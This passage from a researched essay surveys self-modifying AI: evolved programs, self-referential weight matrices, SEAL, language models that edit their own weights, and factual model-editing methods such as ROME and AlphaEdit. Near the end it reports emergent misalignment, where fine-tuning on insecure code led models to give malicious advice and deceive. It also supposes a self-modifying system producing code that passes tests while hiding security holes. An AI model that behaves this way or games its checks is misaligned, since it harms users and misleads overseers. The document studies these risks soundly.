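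Like Lenat's short slots, Push makes random edits less destructive, though it can't make them useful. The early autoconstructive systems solved only fairly easy problems. In 2016 Spector and colleagues reported that a newer version had solved a harder programming benchmark, but their comparison with an ordinary system used only single successful runs, and they called it anecdotal.

Another approach is to evolve the language in which the system writes its programs. In *Evolutionary Software Improvement for Instruction Set Meta-evolution*, Orlov and Sipper thought it was impossible at the time to evolve a whole piece of software, and better to improve one part of an existing system. They used evolution to refine the instruction set of Megavac, their own genetic programming system, for one class of problems. People had done most of the work of redesigning the representation in EURISKO and Soar.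 In Megavac, an evolutionary algorithm did a little of that work, although Orlov and Sipper chose which part it should improve.

### Why nobody evolves whole programs

None of these systems came close to rewriting itself into something much more capable. Yampolskiy (2018) argued in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that evolution had never produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He called a program non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

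He used a system called AI Programmer to show how far the field had to go. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some random characters, and more than 6 million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". He also quoted a literature review that found evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

Yampolskiy's main explanation is that the space of possible programs is enormous and has few gradual paths through it. The phrase "I love all humans" shows how much a gradual path helps. It has 17 characters, including spaces, and each can be one of 27 symbols if capitals are ignored, so there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible phrases of that length. If phrases are scored only as right or wrong, a blind search has to find the correct one by chance. A the search can instead improve gradually if the score is the number of correct characters and it keeps every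 random change that doesn't lower the score. Starting with every character wrong, it then needs only about 1,600 attempts on average.

Programs are often like the all-or-nothing version. A sorting program with one wrong comparison might not sort anything, so it may get no credit for being nearly right. Thompson had the same problem when he tested only for high and low outputs, and he solved it by measuring the average voltage. But it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an operating system. Yampolskiy thought people might have to judge each version themselves, which would make every generation extremely slow.

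He also compared available computing power with estimates of what it might take to repeat natural evolution. One estimate was that simulating the evolution of animal nervous systems in a year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2018 could theoretically do about 10¹⁷. This gap is a serious objection to evolving a human-like mind by brute force, but it doesn't show how much computation it would take to evolve an hour's worth of programming.

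Commenters on the Peaceful Science forum, in a thread also titled *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, raised other objections while arguing about intelligent design. One doubted that anybody could draw a clear line between trivial and non-trivial programs. Others pointed out that software development already has a lot in common with evolution if you count the programmers and users, since teams make small changes, test them and keep what works. Another commenter blamed the scoring rather than evolution. In experiments with Avida, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete, complex functions did evolve when the scores were more like those in biology. These remarks are informal, but the one about scoring fits Thompson's experience well.

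The condition "from scratch" may be the weakest part of Yampolskiy's argument when applied to self-modification. A system that modifies itself starts from a working program, and small changes to such programs are much more manageable. According to *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, evolutionary algorithms can rival human designers in tasks as varied as controlling finless rockets and automatically patching software bugs, though the solutions tend to be limited in complexity.

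Yampolskiy expected that a sufficiently intelligent AI could eventually make software evolution practical by judging the candidate programs. AlphaEvolve, a later system, instead uses language models to write the changes to programs. It still scores the programs automatically and builds on the best ones.

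## Networks that learn to change their own weights

An evolution strategy can adjust its own step size without anybody understanding the designs it produces. In the early 1990s, about ten years before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber proposed a neural network that would go further and rewrite any of its own weights while it ran. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Every weight had a number. The network used special outputs to select a weight by its number, written in binary, and change it, and special inputs to read the weight's current value. In a network with 1,024 weights, ten binary digits were enough to identify any of them.

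In theory, this was already a direct counterexample to the old claim, because the network could change itself without readable rules. But hardly anyone tested such networks until Irie and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, built a version that changes many weights at once.

### One update, step by step

Their network contains a layer with a single matrix of weights, W. At each step the layer takes an input x and produces four things from it:

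y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

- y is the output, which goes on to the rest of the network.
- k is the key, which picks out the response that the layer will change.
- q is the query, which picks out the response that it will use as a target.
- β is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change.

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The layer then applies W to the key and to the query:

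v̄ = W φ(k), the current response to the key
v = W φ(q), the target

Finally, it updates W:

W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here σ maps β into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊗ is the outer product, a table made by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. The update moves W's output for the key towards its output for the query.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs has seven rows of weights, two each for y, k and q and one for β. Suppose the two rows for y form the 2×2 matrix [4 0; 0 8], with a semicolon between the rows. Suppose also that φ(k) = (0.75, 0.25), φ(q) = (0.25, 0.75) and σ(β) = 0.5. For these two rows, the calculation is:

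v̄ = (4·0.75 + 0·0.25, 0·0.75 + 8·0.25) = (3, 2)
v = (4·0.25 + 0·0.75, 0·0.25 + 8·0.75) = (1, 6)
σ(β)(v − v̄) = 0.5·(−2, 4) = (−1, 2)
(−1, 2) ⊗ (0.75, 0.25) = [−0.75 −0.25; 1.5 0.5]
new rows = [3.25 −0.25; 1.5 8.5]

The response to the same key is now (2.375, 3.25), nearly a third of the way from (3, 2) to (1, 6).

The same update also changes the row that produces β. Suppose that row was (2, −2) and φ(x) was (0.5, 0.5), which gives β = 0 and σ(β) = 0.5, as above. The row becomes (1.25, −2.25), so the same input would now give β = −0.5 and σ(β) = 0.38, making the layer's next change to itself weaker. The rows for the key and query change too, so the next update will also differ in what it changes.

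The network learns these choices through gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes weights in small steps to reduce the error. In this layer, gradient descent adjusts only the starting values of W, and W then changes itself. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which puts the same kind of matrix into a transformer, describes the starting values as encoding the "seed self-modification algorithm". This is close to Yudkowsky's seed AI, but he wanted a seed that could understand its own code, whereas this one is a matrix of numbers.

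### How much the changes helped

In DeltaNet, by comparison, one network rewrites the weights of another, but the first network's weights stay fixed after training, so DeltaNet can adapt to a task but can't change how it adapts.

In the image tests, each network saw a few labelled pictures from five unfamiliar classes and then had to classify a new picture from one of them, so guessing would score 20%. In a harder version, a stream of handwritten characters switched without warning to photographs. In another test, one network learned to play six video games and then played levels it had not seen.

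| Test | Self-referential matrix | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, one example per class | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Stream of characters | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Photographs after the switch | 53.3% | 50.4% |
| Six games, normalised score | 20.0 | 18.6 |

On the photographs, a method designed specifically for learning from few examples did better than both, with 53.8% and 67.1%.

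In the games, the same network scored only 15.3 without the ability to change its weights. It scored 16.1 when its changes were undone at regular intervals, so the benefit came from letting changes build up over a whole game. The advantage over DeltaNet was smaller than the typical variation between runs. Changing weights during the task clearly helped, but the network's ability to change how it changed them made little difference except when the task switched.

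These networks were small, with about a million weights in the game experiments, and Irie and colleagues left tests designed to measure self-improvement for later. In the games, the network's learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, but the researchers found its changes to itself hard to interpret beyond that. They warned that nothing guarantees that such changes will keep serving the objective the network was trained on.

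### Hope

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google applied the idea to language models in *Nested Learning* (2025). They compare existing models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A model can use the text in its context, but that text doesn't change its long-term weights.

Behrouz and colleagues' architecture, Hope, has a self-modifying part made of five small networks called memories. One stores content, two produce keys and values, and the other two set the learning rate and how much old content to retain. The weights of all five change as the model reads. Each memory also generates the target for its own update, an approach the researchers trace to Schmidhuber and Irie.

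The rest of Hope's long-term memory consists of blocks of weights that update at different intervals. In a hypothetical example with three blocks that update every 16, 256 and 4,096 words, a 10,000-word document would change them 625, 39 and 2 times. If a fast block loses a fact, a slower block may still have it. Training links the blocks' starting states, so the fast block can recover the lost fact. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes, since its attention responds to every new word and its other weights never change after training.

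Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for Hope in language modelling, absorbing new facts, learning from a few examples, continual learning and reasoning over long texts. These tasks measure how well a model learns and remembers, so a model could do well on all of them without getting better at changing itself. People still chose Hope's update formula, its update intervals and the training that sets its starting weights.

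*VisionHOPE* (2026), a successor to Hope for image recognition, reports that Hope's self-modifying update is unstable in vision when nothing constrains it, and adds a scheme to control the step size. Step size matters because overshooting can compound. If every update goes 2.5 times the distance to the target, it leaves an error 1.5 times as large as before, and ten such updates make the error about 58 times as large. Irie's σ and φ are fixed parts of the formula that prevent this by keeping each step short of the target, whatever update the layer generates.

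### SEAL writes its own lessons

A language model can also change its weights by writing its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which the model writes a "self-edit" containing this data and sometimes settings for the training. An ordinary program then uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model a little further.

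For learning facts from a passage, the loop is:

1. Show the model a passage and ask it to list some implications.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. Ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text, and score the answers against a key.
4. Do this for five lists per passage and 50 passages. For each passage, keep the list whose copy improved most.
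5. Fine-tune the original model to write lists like the winners, and start again with the result.

The copies are only there to test the lists. What lasts is the model's greater skill at writing them.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on new passages. They also tried giving it 200 passages to learn together. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly:

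| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own lists, before the loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own lists, after the loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's lists were slightly better for this purpose than those from GPT-4.1, which is impressive because GPT-4.1 is a much larger model from OpenAI. The loop itself added 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 points with 200. Further rounds produced smaller and smaller gains.

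The second test used ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each self-edit, the model selected from a menu of ways to transform the examples, such as rotating or reflecting them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The test used a model with about a billion weights, 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing.

They generated five self-edits for each test puzzle, or 40 in all. Of these, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20%) before the loop. The model solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. Settings chosen by people solved all of them, but the researchers had picked puzzles that the best such settings could solve. The results are good evidence that the model learned to use the menu, but weak evidence about ARC in general.

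SEAL got better at one step in changing itself, so in a narrow sense this is recursive self-improvement. But it had trouble keeping what it learned. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the same weights on a series of passages, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though its performance didn't collapse completely. They had not trained it to avoid this forgetting.

Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a whole model and then asking it questions. Testing the 250 self-edits in one round therefore takes two to three hours if they run one after another. By contrast, most reward signals for language models need only one model run or a simple check of an answer.

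SEAL also does not receive its own weights as input. Zweiger and colleagues note that providing them would be infeasible, so the model receives only the passage or puzzle and has to learn from experience which self-edits work. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program for improving the system. But that project, like SEAL, limited self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turned into new weights.

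### Models that edit their weights directly

Later in 2026, two research groups removed that fixed procedure. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and its hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers pass along. The model could write code to read and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times in a session. The researchers blocked gradient descent and every other form of training. People had edited individual facts in networks before, but they had chosen the edits themselves.

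In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers had hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were right. It compared its hidden states in the two cases and tried editing a late layer, where they differed most. Its tests showed that this did harm. It then moved to layer 8, averaged the hidden states from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and took the direction u from one average to the other. Its edit was:

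W ← W − 0.05·u·uᵀ·W

This reduces the component of the matrix W's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output would have been (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), it is now (2.85, 4). On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. In five, it decided not to. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, by adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers then ran out of space. The original model sometimes got stuck, once repeating a sentence 549 times, so the edit may have helped it finish answers more than it improved its mathematics. The change was the same in every such layer, so it didn't depend on working out what particular weights do.

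In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, which then solved no problems. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with a typical one, and found a ratio of 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in the others. It then limited the extreme values in the damaged matrix and in 19 healthy ones, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, against 58.5% for the intact model. Limiting them only in the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55%.

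Smaller models in the same family did far worse with the same tools. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion broke itself with random changes and eventually withdrew them, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Access to the weights helped little if a model could not run sensible experiments on them, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected of an unintelligent system with readable code.

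In these sessions, each edit started from the original weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the edits accumulate, so that an edited model wrote the next edit. Their system, SelfWrite, used Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the current model studied its own answers and weights in eight separate sessions and wrote one program per session to edit the weights. The researchers scored the edits on 500 hidden problems, with four attempts at each problem, and kept the best edit if it beat the current model.

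The accepted edits gained 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. Zhang and Li write that every later generation found a further improvement, but their fifth generation gained nothing. The gain of 0.1 points is two more correct answers out of 2,000. Picking the best of eight scores also makes a gain likely even when the edits have no effect. If each score is equally likely to rise or fall at random, at least one of the eight will rise 99.6% of the time.

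Problems that were not used to choose the edits are a better test. On 500 of these, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error, and they did not compare how well the edited models and the original write further edits. SelfWrite has the structure of recursive self-improvement, but it is too early to say that the model became better at writing edits.

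### How much a system can see and change

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) places self-modifying systems on a spectrum according to how much of themselves they can change and how much they can inspect. At the far end is a "fully self-referential" agent, which can observe and modify any part of itself.

| System | What it can change | What it can inspect | What people fixed |
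|---|---|---|---|
| Irie's matrix | Every weight in the layer | The layer's responses to its own keys and queries | Update formula, training of starting weights |
| Hope | Its memories, including those that control learning | The memories' responses | Update formula, intervals, training of starting weights |
| SEAL | Its weights, by choosing data and settings | The passage or puzzle | Fine-tuning method, reward |
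| Fan's model | Most of its weights | Weights, hidden states, graded answers | Tools, goal, final check |
| SelfWrite | Its weights, within size limits | Weights, hidden states, graded answers | Tools, hidden test, rule for accepting edits |

Irie's matrix is well along the spectrum in what it can change, but it retrieves its own responses without any account of why they are useful. The Qwen models can form a hypothesis about a weight matrix and test it, although their explanations of their own edits may be wrong even when the edits work.

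Schaul also divides an agent into fixed parts, learned parts that carry over from one task to the next, and transient parts that do not. Irie's matrix could change how it learned during a video game, but its changes to itself were transient because the researchers reset them at the end of each game. Only its starting weights, which ordinary training produced, carried over to the next game.

He argues that making more of a system modifiable can only raise the limit on what it could achieve, since it can always leave the new parts unchanged. He adds that the learning process may interfere. That exception seems to matter a great deal in practice. Giving EURISKO access to its own control loop produced only bugs, and Hope's update became unstable on vision tasks without a limit on its steps.

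### Learning from one's own output

SEAL trains on text it wrote itself, which raises an older doubt about whether a system can learn anything that way. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that copying one's own output is not a way to improve. A successor that perfectly matches its predecessor's output is no better than the predecessor, and nothing ensures that an imperfect copy differs for the better.

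Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, and each successor is trained to match ten of its predecessor's answers. The first successor might be trained on seven yeses and answer "yes" 70% of the time, and the next might drop back to 50%. The rate keeps drifting until one successor is trained on ten identical answers, and from then on every model gives only that answer. There is a 60% chance that this answer is "yes", so if "yes" is correct, expected accuracy is still 60%, but the model can no longer give the other answer.

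Outside data can correct the drift, and Zenil and colleagues show that this works even if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Each generation multiplies the influence of the model's original error by 1 − α, where α is that generation's share of outside data. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining influence after 99 generations is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100, and it keeps falling. If the shares shrink faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the influence never falls below 1/2.

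They conclude that recursive self-improvement requires a process that proposes changes and judges them by some standard other than resemblance to the model's current output. The standard could come from experiments, proof checkers or measured performance. They call this process "symbolic model synthesis" but define it by what a system does. A neural network that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or causal models would qualify, so the name alone does not support the old claim.

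This requirement is in some tension with methods that reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Zweiger and colleagues cite several that improved mathematical performance without an answer key. Suppose a model answers each of eight yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and each of two others correctly 40% of the time. Its average score is 56%. If it always gave its more common answer, it would score 80% without outside help, but it would get the other two questions wrong every time, and a second round would add nothing. Zenil's argument is right about copying and probably right about continued improvement, but a model can make a limited gain by using what it already knows more consistently.

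SEAL easily passes their test, because the passages come from outside, as do the questions and answers that decide which lists to keep. Its gains can be divided roughly into three parts. Training on the passage alone gained only 0.8 points over no training at all. Adding the model's own lists, before any test had selected among them, gained another 6.2 points, although the lists could not contain information absent from both the passage and the model. Rewriting had evidently made the same information easier to learn, which Zenil and colleagues accept can happen when a learner has limited resources. Selecting lists with an outside test added the last 7.3 points.

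The dependence on prepared questions also limits SEAL, because most text doesn't come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions with the passage available. The passage would still provide some outside check, but the model could raise its score by writing easier questions, much as EURISKO's H59 got its rating by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries. Schaul regards this as the central difficulty for any closed system, since feedback can correct the system's behaviour but can't correct errors in the feedback itself. He gives mathematics as a promising case, because a model could invent both the theorems and the proofs and a separate proof checker would still reject invalid proofs.

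## Changing one thing in a trained network and finding what else has changed

Fan's model scored the edits to its weights by how many mathematics problems it could solve afterwards. That test could not have detected damage to its knowledge of other subjects, such as geography. Researchers who edit individual facts in language models look for such damage because they want to change one fact without changing anything else. Their results are the most direct test of the strongest form of the old claim, that knowledge spread over many weights is hard to change selectively.

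### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. They first had to find where a model stores a fact. For this they used causal tracing, here on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights:

1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its hidden states. It predicts "Seattle".
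2. Run it again, adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". It will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state to its recorded value. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that state matters.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect at the end of the name.

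Meng and colleagues therefore treated one weight matrix in a feed-forward part, W, as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying W by the key gives a value, which represents things the model associates with that subject. ROME changes W so that one key gives a new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ
Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

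- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over texts that begin with different random words.
- v\* is the new value. Gradient descent searches for one that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much how it completes "Space Needle is a".
- C records which directions the layer's other keys tend to use, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from the busiest directions.
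- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The change to W is therefore one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (1, 0). Let W be [1 0; 0 0], which gives Seattle for both, and let C be [4 0; 0 1]. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

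C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)
(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
Λ = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 1.25 = (−0.8, 0.8)
W′ = [1 0; 0 0] + [−0.2 −0.8; 0.2 0.8] = [0.8 −0.8; 0.2 0.8]

The Space Needle's value is now exactly (0, 1), or Paris. The market's value has moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), so it is still mostly Seattle. Without C, it would have moved to (0.5, 0.5).

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. After a single edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the question. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was still correct, the model preferred the old answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement inserted it just as reliably but lowered the score for neighbours to 40.4%.

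These are good results for a deliberate edit to a distributed store. They count against the strongest form of the claim, at least for single, simple facts like these.

ROME was less successful with many facts. Its performance began to deteriorate at 32 edits in tests by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, who extended it into a method called MEMIT. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and calculates one update for a whole batch of facts:

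Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to a layer's matrix, K₁ holds the new facts' keys, R holds the differences between those keys' target values and their current values, and C₀ plays the same role as C. ROME forces the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. With the same invented numbers, MEMIT would move the Space Needle only to (0.44, 0.56), but the market would stay at (0.89, 0.11).

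Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in about seven and a half hours. Afterward, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the facts. With ROME, the figure was 50.2%, about what choosing between the two at random would give.

### Where the fact is and where to change it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts were stored in the model. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this match held for individual facts.

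They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several different layers. If tracing located the fact, edits should have worked better in the layers where the trace was strongest. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them.

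Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing was still useful more generally, because it drew attention to the feed-forward parts and to the end of the subject's name. But a system choosing where to edit a particular fact would have done better to try different layers and record which edits worked than to rely on tracing.

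### Facts that should have changed and facts that should not

A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would conclude that it was now in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such consequences and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. ROME and MEMIT even treat "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts, each of which needs its own edit.

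A symbolic database can have the same fault if it stores each building's city and country separately. If it has a rule that a building is in the same country as its city, changing the city also changes the country. A programmer can also see from the rule why the country changed, which is harder to find out from a weight matrix.

The opposite problem is that facts change when they shouldn't. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these side effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations. In the invented example, the market moved slightly towards Paris because its key overlapped with the Space Needle's. Representations can also overlap in ways people would not expect from the subjects' meanings.

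Small side effects accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited GPT-J one fact after another using two methods, ROME and MEMIT. Both methods gradually erased earlier edits and damaged neighbouring facts, and ROME eventually caused a sudden collapse. MEMIT erased only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

### A guarantee with limits

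Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out side effects mathematically. Their method allows only changes that satisfy

ΔK₀ = 0

where K₀ holds the keys of the facts to preserve. If multiplying the change by those keys gives zero, the values for those facts cannot move.

In the invented example, the market's key is (1, 0), so a change that responds only to the second number in a key can't affect it. Changing W to [1 −1; 0 1] gives (0, 1) for the Space Needle and leaves the market at (1, 0). This example leaves out AlphaEdit's term for keeping edits small. If a third fact with the key (0, 1) also needs protection, no change is possible, because every key in this small layer is a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A real layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room for edits, though still a limited amount.

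The guarantee is also only approximate in practice. Fang and colleagues can't list every fact stored in a model, so they estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Few directions are completely unused, so they treat a direction as free if the sample hardly uses it. The table gives percentages from the CounterFact tests, which used different models, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Method and model | Edits | Prefers new answer | Also when rephrased | Neighbouring facts, before and after |
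|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100 | 96.4 | 78.1, 75.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 83.5, 50.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 83.5, 73.7 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 89.5, 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 89.5, 67.9 |

The Llama 3 edits came in successive batches, which is harder for MEMIT than inserting everything at once. AlphaEdit did clearly better than MEMIT on these edits, but the score for neighbouring facts still fell by more than 21 points.

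In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same figures as Fang and colleagues on the original models, then continued up to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original study, but deteriorated after about 5,000. The method also worked less consistently on newer models, whose layers don't always match its assumptions about where to edit.

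Suresh and Hariharan also found that large numbers of edits weakened general reading and reasoning skills and changed how models refused unsafe requests. The edits changed facts such as which city is a country's capital and had nothing to do with refusals, so an engineer who checked only those facts would have had no reason to test refusals too.

### Tests that gave the answer away

Most of the early success rates came from lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that two testing practices inflated the scores most. The tests supplied the correct earlier words of the answer as the model was answering, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one. This would hide the error of one edited model, which correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize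 in physics and then kept repeating his name.

Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on questions the models had previously got wrong, letting the models write their own answers and decide when to stop. On one Llama 2 model, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5%, and the six methods averaged 38.5%.

After 1,000 successive edits, the average over the three models they tested was about 9%. The Llama 2 results show how differently the methods failed:

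| Method | New facts answered correctly | Unrelated knowledge preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE, which stores edits in an added module | 1.5% | 100% |

The model edited with ROME lost almost everything. Fine-tuning added about half of the new facts but overwrote most of the model's old knowledge. GRACE preserved the old knowledge, but the model could hardly use the new facts. AlphaEdit was not one of the six methods, and its CounterFact scores come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, which does not show what the model would write by itself.

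Editing methods published in 2026 still have trouble with successive changes. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE, a method for editing facts that share a subject, and tests whether edited models can use the new facts when following instructions. RoSE beat AlphaEdit and two other methods for up to 20 edits on Llama 3.1 8B, with an overall score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% after 40. On a Qwen model, it was still ahead after 40 edits, at 64.9%.

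Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping new facts outside the weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) describe such a system in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. It looks up relevant new information, adds it to the question and makes the model's old answer less likely. They report that it outperforms existing methods for continual editing on three benchmarks. A system that updates itself this way changes its scaffold, which is easier to read and to undo.

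People can therefore make a targeted change to distributed knowledge, so the strongest form of the old claim is wrong. Good evidence supports a weaker form, that each edit has side effects that are hard to predict and that these accumulate until the model performs worse.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

The side effects described so far are mostly lost or altered facts, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

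*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known demonstration, by Betley and colleagues earlier that year. They fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities that nobody had asked for. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began giving toxic responses to general questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice, deception and broadly harmful preferences among the results. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model designed for programming.

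The experiment included two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the shift. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. This second result is more surprising, because the assistant in the training examples was still writing insecure code. What the model learned evidently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

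According to *Follow the Gradient*, later work found that different fine-tunes of this kind converge on much the same internal representation of general misalignment. This general solution is more stable and fits the training examples better than one that is harmful only in the narrow task.

A toy model with two weights shows how training might change a model's behavior generally rather than only in code. One weight, s, influences the model's answers on every subject, and the other, c, influences only its code. Harmfulness in code is 3s + c, and harmfulness on other subjects is 3s. Both weights start at 0, and the training examples require 3s + c = 1. Gradient descent changes s three times as fast as c, because s has three times the effect, and it stops at s = 0.3 and c = 0.1. Harmfulness on other subjects has risen from 0 to 0.9, although none of the training examples covered them. If the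 data also included harmless answers on other subjects, training would settle at s = 0 and c = 1.

Real networks are far more complicated than the toy model, but it suggests that changing a shared representation can affect everything that uses it. Sharing may also help developers, because a single direction may be easier to monitor than thousands of unrelated changes. *Follow the Gradient* investigates whether training on the insecure examples would change the weights in ways that resemble the changes that would produce the harmful answers, which is another possible warning sign.

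A self-modifying system could easily make this mistake. Suppose it fine-tuned a copy of itself on code that ran quickly and passed every functional test but contained security holes the tests didn't cover. The copy's programming scores would go up, and the system would discover the change in the copy's character only if it also asked the copy about things other than programming.

### Side effects in ordinary programs

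Changes to large programs written by people can have side effects too. When EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own readable code, it usually introduced a bug.

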